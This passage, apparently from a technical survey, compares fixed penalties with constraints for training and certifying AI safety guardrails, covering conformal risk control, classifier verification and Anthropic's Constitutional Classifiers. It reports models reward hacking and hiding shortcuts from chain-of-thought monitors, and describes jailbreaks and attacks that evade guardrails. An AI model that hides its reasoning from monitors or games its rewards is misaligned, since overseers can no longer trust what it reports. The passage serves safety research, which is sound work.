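The test's confidence bound assumes that the average cost roughly follows a normal distribution, which can fail when harm is rare and severe. Suppose nearly every answer costs −0.1, but one in 10,000 costs +2,000. The true mean is about +0.1, which is over the limit. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of including none of the severe ones, in which case the model passes easily.

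Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution and needs only a known range of costs, but it requires far more data. If costs lie between −10 and +10, a measured mean of −0.1 needs about 60,000 prompts to pass, compared with 271 under the normal approximation.

When a candidate model fails the test, developers must decide what to use instead. The framework counts "no solution found" as safe by definition, but if a company keeps using its old model, that model may exceed the limit by more than the rejected candidate did.

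### From the tested requests to the deployed ones

Conformal risk control adjusts a system that is already trained. The system has a setting λ that makes it more cautious, such as the cut-off of a guardrail. Developers measure a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and B on n calibration examples, which they keep for choosing the setting, and pick the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Bigr)\le\alpha.$$

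Adding B amounts to assuming that the next, unseen example has the worst possible loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the theorem that the expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

For the company's 1% limit, the loss could be 1 if a harmful answer gets past the guardrail and 0 otherwise. With 999 risky requests, the setting may let through at most nine harmful answers, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. With 99 requests, it may let through none.

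The 1% is an average over the calibration examples and the next request, so it doesn't bound the rate for the one setting a company ends up with. With 999 examples, the true rate can exceed 1% for about 46% of calibration sets, and lower rates for the others bring the average down to 1%. The 299-example rule for detectors, by contrast, protects against an unlucky calibration set.

The theorem also requires that more caution never increases the loss on any example. Most detectors satisfy this, because a stricter cut-off only blocks more. A guardrail that rewrites answers might not, since a stricter setting could replace a mediocre answer with a worse one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, no matter how low the limit is set.

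One repair is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. Losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 at three increasingly cautious settings would become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes this repair and a less conservative one that smooths the average loss instead of each example's loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that one more example hardly changes the system's performance. The guarantee could therefore hold for some methods without the repair.

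The most demanding assumption is that the calibration examples and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The next request is then statistically no different from the calibration examples. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical data may violate this assumption.

Ordinary changes in traffic can make a system violate a constraint it met in development. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of risky requests in English and 8% of those in other languages. If 5% of risky requests are in other languages, the overall rate is 0.875%, which meets a 1% limit. If that share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 2%, although the assistant treats each kind of request as before.

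Separate limits for each kind of request solve this problem. If the rate is at most 1% in every language, the overall rate is at most 1% for any mix of languages. But each kind of request then needs its own calibration examples, and the limits don't cover kinds that nobody included. Recalibrating on recent traffic helps with gradual changes, as long as people can label new examples faster than the traffic changes.

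An attacker changes the traffic on purpose. If successful attacks replace half a percent of risky requests, the overall rate in the example rises from 0.875% to about 1.37%. The average hardly matters for the attacker's own requests, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it every time. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for HC-RLHF assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same, and they warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

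### Certifying a guarded system

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses related statistics to certify a language model together with its guardrail. The system writes an answer claim by claim. After each claim, a guardrail model scores the text so far, and if the score is bad enough, the system goes back and tries again. If it gets stuck, it adds small random changes to the model's internal states to produce different text.

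Kang and colleagues run the system on calibration prompts, average the guardrail's risk scores, and calculate an upper bound. If the average is 5%, the bound at 95% confidence is just under 7% with 1,000 prompts and about 12% with 100. Their proof bounds only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each answer.

Developers can also certify several settings at once by dividing the permitted chance of error among them. With 20 settings and a 5% chance of error overall, for example, each setting gets 0.25%. They can then pick any certified setting without weakening the guarantee, which avoids the problem of repeated attempts.

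In tests on two collections of harmful requests with attack text added, C-SafeGen's measured average risk stayed below the bounds, and every setting certified for a risk limit of 0.10 met it. C-SafeGen had lower risk than the unprotected model and the four other defenses tested. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when it stored intermediate calculations. Choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds.

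These results don't show whether the constraint would hold against an attacker who adapts to the guardrail. Kang and colleagues optimized the attack text against the underlying language model, not the guarded system. An attacker who knew about the guardrail could optimize against both the model and the guardrail, and the old calibration prompts would then be a poor guide to the new attacks.

### Checking a whole region

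Formal verification tries to avoid depending on samples by proving that a property holds for every point in a region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it to three guardrail classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

A region of text is hard to define, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Kezins and colleagues therefore looked at the classifier's last internal state, the list of numbers x from which the final layer calculates a score:

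$$\text{score}=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting states, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ in each direction. The lowest score in the box comes from

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b.$$

If even that score is above the cut-off, the classifier flags every state in the box. Suppose there are two directions, with $x_1$ between 1 and 3, $x_2$ between −1 and 2, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. The lowest value is 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a score of 0.5. The box passes with a cut-off of 0.48, but with a cut-off of 0.80 the classifier fails to flag at least one state in it.

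All three classifiers had holes, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts or lowered the cut-off enough to catch every harmful prompt in a separate test.

A hole in a box need not correspond to any real prompt, because most of a box in thousands of dimensions is empty. But Kezins and colleagues also scored the prompts they had used to build the boxes, and some known toxic prompts scored from 0.002 to 0.070, far below every cut-off, so these misses involve real prompts. A box that contains a missed prompt must have a hole, so the result for the single boxes is unsurprising. Ordinary testing on the same 10,000 prompts would also have found those misses.

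The researchers then replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful states and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. The table compares this certified share with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test prompts. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught, normal cut-off | Certified share, normal cut-off | Certified share, lower cut-off | False alarms, lower cut-off |
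|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

For Llama, the normal and lower cut-offs are the same. BERT reaches 100% certified coverage only with a cut-off that flags more than half of harmless prompts. The certified shares also rank the classifiers differently than the test does. These shares describe the fitted distribution, which may match the real one poorly. This is especially so for Llama, where Kezins and colleagues had to use a simplified version that ignores how the directions vary together.

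The proof covers only the final layer, not the much larger network that turns text into the internal state, so a disguised request may produce a state outside the region. There is no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as help with weapons. Nobody can turn a hole back into the text that would exploit it. The region also comes from a sample of known prompts, so the method depends on examples and is incomplete for the same reason red teaming is.

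### From a score to real harm

HC-RLHF and C-SafeGen both certify a score produced by a learned model. If the score is wrong, more data makes developers more confident in it.

The cost model in HC-RLHF, like those in LARA, was trained only on rankings of answers, so a cost of 0 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. Adding 5 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged but could make a model that passes the test fail it. C-SafeGen uses the same guardrail model to choose which claims to rewrite and to measure the risk of the result, so any harm the guardrail model fails to detect during writing will also be missing from the certificate.

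Developers can correct for known errors. If a grader wrongly marks a share a of harmless answers as harmful and misses a share b of harmful ones, the true harm rate h follows from the measured rate m:

$$h=\frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs and misses 30% of violations, a measured violation rate of 2% means a true rate of about 1.4%. This correction is valid only while both error rates stay the same, and training against the grader changes them.

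Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90 of them. Training then removes everything the grader flags, so the measured rate of harmful answers falls to zero. The true rate is 1% if the 90 answers become harmless, because the ten that the grader missed remain, but it is still 10% if the 90 become harmful in ways the grader misses. This over-optimization also affects red-teaming models.

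A training accident at Google shows how training against a measure can make it a less reliable sign of the behavior it stands for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

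Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the features of the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

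This was a penalty, not a constraint, but a constraint on the same measure would face the same problem. Let s be the share of tasks on which a model takes a shortcut and v the share of those shortcuts that it mentions. A limit on mentions is

$$s\,v\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and mentions 90% of those shortcuts, and a constraint limits mentioned shortcuts to 1% of tasks. The model can meet the limit by taking shortcuts on only 1.1% of tasks and still mentioning 90% of them, or by still taking them on 20% of tasks and mentioning only 5%. If shortcuts earn reward, the second solution scores higher on the objective.

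Primal-dual training would push the model in the same direction as the penalty did. The pressure could become stronger than under a fixed penalty, because the multiplier rises until mentions fall below the limit. But the pressure fades once mentions are below the limit, so a loose limit might do less damage. Google didn't test one in its run.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That reasoning is worth protecting as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal reward hacking far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

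A penalty applied only to a model's final output may still change its reasoning. In small experiments, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a property of the output also removed it from the model's chain of thought (CoT). For instance, a model penalized in training for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

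A better safeguard is to keep at least one measure of harm, such as human reviews of a random sample of answers, out of training and use it only to check the result. Its error rates are then less likely to shift as the model learns. But if developers retrain whenever the reviews go badly and release the first model that does well, they also select for harm that reviewers miss. This effect is much weaker than it would be if the measure guided every training step, but it grows with each attempt.

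## Constrained and unconstrained guardrails compared

A fixed penalty relies on the same examples and measures of harm as a constraint, so it doesn't avoid any of these problems, and the choice between the two has to rest on other grounds. Ramirez and colleagues give three reasons to avoid fixed penalties when a requirement is non-negotiable. There may be no penalty weight that produces the right model, finding a usable weight takes repeated training runs, and the limit no longer appears in the optimization problem.

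Their exception for preferences is reasonable. If a company prefers concise answers from its chatbot, no particular length separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so any limit would be arbitrary.

### When no weight gives the right answer

If the objective and the constraint are convex, a fixed penalty can work. Its weight has to equal the final multiplier, as c = 4 did in the worked example with harm rates. To show what can go wrong without convexity, Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with a single variable:

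$$\min_{0\le x\le\pi/2}\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sin x\le 0.5.$$

The value of cos x falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted x, π/6. With a fixed penalty, we instead minimize cos x + c sin x. The second derivative is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

| Method | Resulting x | sin x (limit 0.5) | cos x |
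|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | π/6 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fixed penalty, c below 1 | π/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty, c above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Minimizing the weighted sum breaks the limit when c is below 1 and gives the worst possible value of the objective when c is above 1. At c = 1, the two endpoints tie. The constrained solution, π/6, has a multiplier of about 0.58, but using it as the weight doesn't help, because the sum at π/6 is then 1.15, its highest value on the interval.

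The example proves that this failure can happen, but Ramirez and colleagues don't measure how often it does in large networks. It may be rare in language models, because LARA's derivation implies that the right fixed weight gives exactly the constrained solution when the objective penalizes drift and the model can produce any distribution of answers. Real models only approximate the second condition.

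Plain primal-dual training also fails on the counterexample, because the Lagrangian is concave in x for every multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues report that x then oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end. With a strongly damped multiplier, they recovered the solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. This result supports the augmented Lagrangian and related methods more than multipliers in general.

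A fixed weight can solve the problem too, if it applies only to the violation:

$$\cos x+\gamma\max(0,\,\sin x-0.5).$$

With γ = 2, the total is 0.87 at π/6 and 1 at both ends, so π/6 minimizes it. Any γ above √3 (about 1.73) gives the same minimizer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because they consider them principled methods of constrained optimization.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a penalty on violations gives exactly the constrained solutions when each weight exceeds its constraint's multiplier and the Lagrangian with those multipliers never falls below the best feasible value of the objective. The second requirement amounts to having no duality gap. The cosine problem has a gap, so γ must be three times the multiplier there instead of just above it.

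Developers don't know in advance how large the weight must be, and they may choose a huge one to be safe. However, *CSPO* (2026) warns that large weights can amplify training noise and make a policy overly conservative, as may have happened with CS-RLHF.

### The cost of finding a weight

To illustrate the search for a weight, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections active. They started with one weight that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest two. Including the two starting runs, the search took seven full training runs:

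| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The experiment repeats one from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, a 2022 paper that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien co-wrote. That paper presents a constrained method as a way to avoid this trial and error.

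The search shows how hard it is to hit a target by adjusting a weight, but missing the target did little harm here. All seven networks classified between 99.96% and 100% of the training images correctly, and the second run already met the limit. Ramirez and colleagues kept searching because they wanted a result within one percentage point of 50%, and the network they finally accepted was slightly over the limit.

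Their other test shows a larger loss. They trained a classifier on 400 artificial points, half in each class, and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes led to an average of 70%, with 84% accuracy, but none of the weights led to 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with only 74% accuracy.

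Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search would probably find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83. The test therefore shows that a wide range of step sizes works, while the range of suitable weights is narrow.

With the multiplier, the median time of five runs was 5.2% longer in the 400-point test and 1.6% longer in the digit test. These increases are no larger than the variation between runs. This overhead hardly matters if the alternative is training seven times. But both tests were small, and neither involved a safety requirement.

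*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) comes closer to a safety requirement, with a controller that had to follow power demand while keeping temperatures within limits. The version with learned multipliers had the lowest violation rate, while small fixed weights such as 0.1 and 0.2 led to costly violations. Similarly, in red teaming, DiveR-CT's success rate stayed near its limit in different settings, while the rate with a fixed weight varied.

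Other experiments contradict the claim that multipliers are easy to tune. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods sensitive to the multiplier's step size on simulated driving tasks, where an oscillating multiplier visibly disturbed training. The problem was worst for a method that used a separate network to predict a multiplier for each situation. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues consider the evidence for automatic updates limited.

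These fixes add their own settings. Stooke and colleagues made their fix easier to tune by making it insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It treats both the ordinary update and the one from Stooke and colleagues as special cases. It tested the method only in simulation.

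Ramirez and colleagues want constrained training to work without special tuning, as ordinary training mostly does, but say that today's methods often fall short. Until those methods improve, a team with a working penalty and time for a few extra runs can reasonably keep the penalty, provided that it checks the result against a limit.

### What happens inside the limit

Once a model is safely inside its limit, neither a multiplier nor a penalty on violations pushes it to stay there or become safer.

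Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, found that this can cause what they call constraint drift. Training on the objective pushes the model back over the limit, the method corrects it, and the cycle repeats. They fitted a curve to 100 noisy measurements under the rule that it must never slope downward, then checked the slope at 10,000 points. They repeated this 100 times with each method:

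| Method | Runs without any violation | Average share of points in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on violations | 2 of 100 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 2 of 100 | 2.0% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 of 100 | 0.5% |
| Neural slack variables | 100 of 100 | 0% |
| Network built so that it can't slope downward | 100 of 100 | 0% |

Neural slack variables are the method that Wiedemann and colleagues propose. A second network s, whose output can never be negative, learns alongside the first. Training penalizes the gap between s and the slope of the curve:

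$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\bigl(f'(x)-s(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The second network can't match the slope perfectly, so some of this penalty remains even when the curve meets the rule. The remaining penalty keeps the slope from drifting back. The method fitted the data slightly worse than the others and took about 40% longer than the penalty method.

The experiment directly challenges the recommendation of Ramirez and colleagues, since the ordinary Lagrangian broke the rule at more points than the penalty did. It isn't evidence for fixed weighted sums, because Wiedemann and colleagues didn't test them. Their penalty applied only to violations, and its weight grew during training. They also used a very strict standard, counting a single bad point out of 10,000 as failure. A chatbot with a 1% limit on harm can tolerate some drift if its developers aim a little below 1%.

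Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address the missing incentive more directly. If v is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, their penalty is

$$\begin{cases}v&\text{if }v\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{v/\alpha}-1)&\text{if }v<0.\end{cases}$$

Inside the limit, the penalty is negative, so it rewards the policy for keeping its cost further below the limit. This reward levels off, because one that kept growing at the same rate could lead a robot to avoid every risk and never reach its goal. With α = 1, the incentive to reduce the cost further is 61% of its full strength when the policy is half a unit inside the limit, and 5% when it is three units inside. Hazra and colleagues report that their method balanced reward and safety better than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

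A fixed penalty on the whole cost rewards reducing harm even below the limit. If two equally helpful assistants have harm rates of 0.9% and 0.1%, the weighted sum favors the safer one, while a 1% limit treats them as equal. Developers can combine the two approaches by adding a small fixed penalty to a constrained problem. In the worked example with a loose limit of 4%, the assistant stops at a harm rate of 3%. A penalty with a weight of 1 would lower that to 2.5%, and the limit would still rule out anything above 4%.

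### Stating the limit

Ramirez and colleagues' remaining argument is that constraints improve accountability by making changes to a requirement visible. Raising a constraint's limit from 1% to 2% clearly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight from 5 to 3 may relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. With a penalty, a language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers could end up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

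This is a good argument for writing the limit down, but developers can do that without using it in training. A company could announce a 1% limit, train with a fixed penalty, and reject every model that fails the test. Anyone could then check the company's claim. Using the constraint in training mainly makes a model more likely to pass on the first attempt. A company can also change a public limit, as Shah did when training became unstable, although the change is at least easy to see.

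### Where the limits enter Anthropic's guardrails

Anthropic's guardrails to block help with weapons use stated limits, but not in training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as it appears. Both learn from examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

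For an output of T fragments with the label y, the output classifier's training loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\bigl(y,\,p_k\bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the estimated probability of harm after k fragments. The first term rewards ordinary text prediction and keeps training stable. Its λ is a fixed weight, not a multiplier. Mistakes on harmless examples raise the loss like any other mistakes, but the formula contains no limit on refusals and no term for computation.

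Sharma and colleagues imposed the limits afterwards, when they chose cut-offs for the two classifiers. They tried different combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three conditions. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single questions, and its refusal rate on longer conversations could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, its refusal rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 5 percentage points. This is a constrained problem of the Neyman-Pearson kind, and it is easy to solve because changing a cut-off doesn't require retraining.

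Sharma and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%. The researchers wanted this increase to be reasonable and used smaller classifiers to reduce it, but they set no numerical limit.

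The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. In the better-known result, no participant found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of red teaming, but that test used an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of traffic. No red team attacked the later version with the low refusal rate, so the study doesn't show that one system achieved both results.

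*Constitutional Classifiers++* closes that gap. Its final version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states at almost no cost. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to refuse. Here are the four systems that Anthropic compared:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
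|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final version would add less than 1%.

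Most of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% must have a cause other than the change in design, such as stricter calibration, different rules or different traffic, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. Anthropic set the rebuilt system's cut-offs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The red-team results are also less certain than they look in the table. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found one such attack on the final version in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the system in the third row, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the older design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the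 bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Across both generations, the two requirements entered at different stages:

| Requirement | Training objective | Choice of cut-off | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few needless refusals | mistakes on harmless examples count, without a limit | explicit limits on test conversations | measured on production traffic |
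| Low computing cost | absent | no stated limit, although the first stage's cut-off determines how much traffic reaches the second | measured |

This practice supports the accountability argument, since Anthropic published both the limits and the results. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that limits have to guide training, as they do in WOODS, because Anthropic didn't compare its classifiers with ones trained under a limit. Such training might produce classifiers that catch more harm at very low refusal rates.

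### Tuning a guardrail by search

Many companies rent a model and can change only what surrounds it. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, treated that as a search problem. Four optional safety instructions and three settings for a harm filter gave 48 possible guardrails around a model with 7 billion weights. The search looked for the lowest value of

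$$0.4\,m+0.4\,j+0.1\,b+0.1\,t,$$

where m and j are the success rates of requests for malware and of jailbreaks, b is the share of harmless requests whose answers a classifier marked as harmful, and t is the delay, all on comparable scales. These are fixed penalties with hand-picked weights.

A standard search program tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir then tested the best five on 50 prompts of each kind. The search found configurations about as good as the best from a full test of all 48, in roughly an eighth of the time, but it didn't produce a safe system. With all four instructions and the filter's "mild" setting, jailbreaks still succeeded 90% of the time and malware requests 40% of the time. A 5% limit on the success rate of either kind of attack would have rejected this configuration, whereas choosing by a weighted sum always selects a configuration,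 even when all of them are bad.

No choice of weights could fix the problems with the measurements. The "strict" setting blocked answers with an estimated harm probability of at least 0.8, while the "mild" one blocked everything from 0.5, so the strict filter was the more permissive. The same classifier served as filter and judge. If the cut-off for judging was 0.5, every answer still classified as harmful under the mild setting must have been one of the filter's stock refusals, since the filter had already replaced everything else above 0.5. Because b counts harmful-looking answers, not refusals, a guardrail that refused every harmless request could score well on it.

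Abdulkadir suggests that a real deployment should treat the measures separately, possibly as constraints. A search like this one could easily do that by discarding every setting over a limit and ranking the rest. However, it would need many more prompts, because a rate measured on ten prompts can only be a multiple of 10%, which is too coarse to check a 1% limit.

### Property by property

The table compares a fixed penalty on the whole cost with a constraint enforced by a multiplier.

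| Property | Fixed penalty | Constraint | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the number developers set | how much of the objective one unit of harm is worth | the most harm they accept | definition |
| Training cost | one run for each weight tried, seven in the digit test | 1.6% to 5.2% more per run, plus any tuning of the multiplier | measured on small tasks unrelated to safety |
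| Stability | the weight can't oscillate | the multiplier can oscillate and may need damping | measured for constraints, mostly in simulations and small classifiers |
| Auditability | someone has to state the limit separately | the limit is part of the problem | argued |
| Conflicting requirements | returns a compromise without warning | finds no feasible model, and the multipliers keep growing | mathematics |
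| Wrong measure of harm | constant pressure to exploit the error | pressure that rises until the measured harm meets the limit | argued |

Few experiments isolate the constraint's effect on safety itself. DiveR-CT's comparison at equal success rates comes closest, but it measures the variety of attacks rather than harm to users. In the tests of CS-RLHF and WOODS, the competing methods differed in ways besides the constraint.

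The two methods can fail differently when limits conflict, as the company's do. A fixed penalty would make the assistant either answer or refuse all the ambiguous requests, depending on which error had the larger weight, and training would not reveal that the limits were impossible to meet together. Multipliers would make the assistant alternate between answering them all and refusing them all. On average, each error would exceed its limit by 1.25 percentage points, so both multipliers would grow in every round. Ramirez and colleagues consider endless growth a useful sign that a limit is unattainable. But if nobody monitors the multipliers, they eventually outweigh helpfulness, and the run ends with a model that is worse than the compromise.

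If the measure of harm is wrong, either a fixed weight or a limit could do better, depending on how strict the limit is. To test this, an experiment could train two models against the same flawed cost model, one with a fixed weight and one with a limit, until both had the same measured harm. Human reviewers who didn't know which model was which could then count the harmful answers that the cost model had missed.
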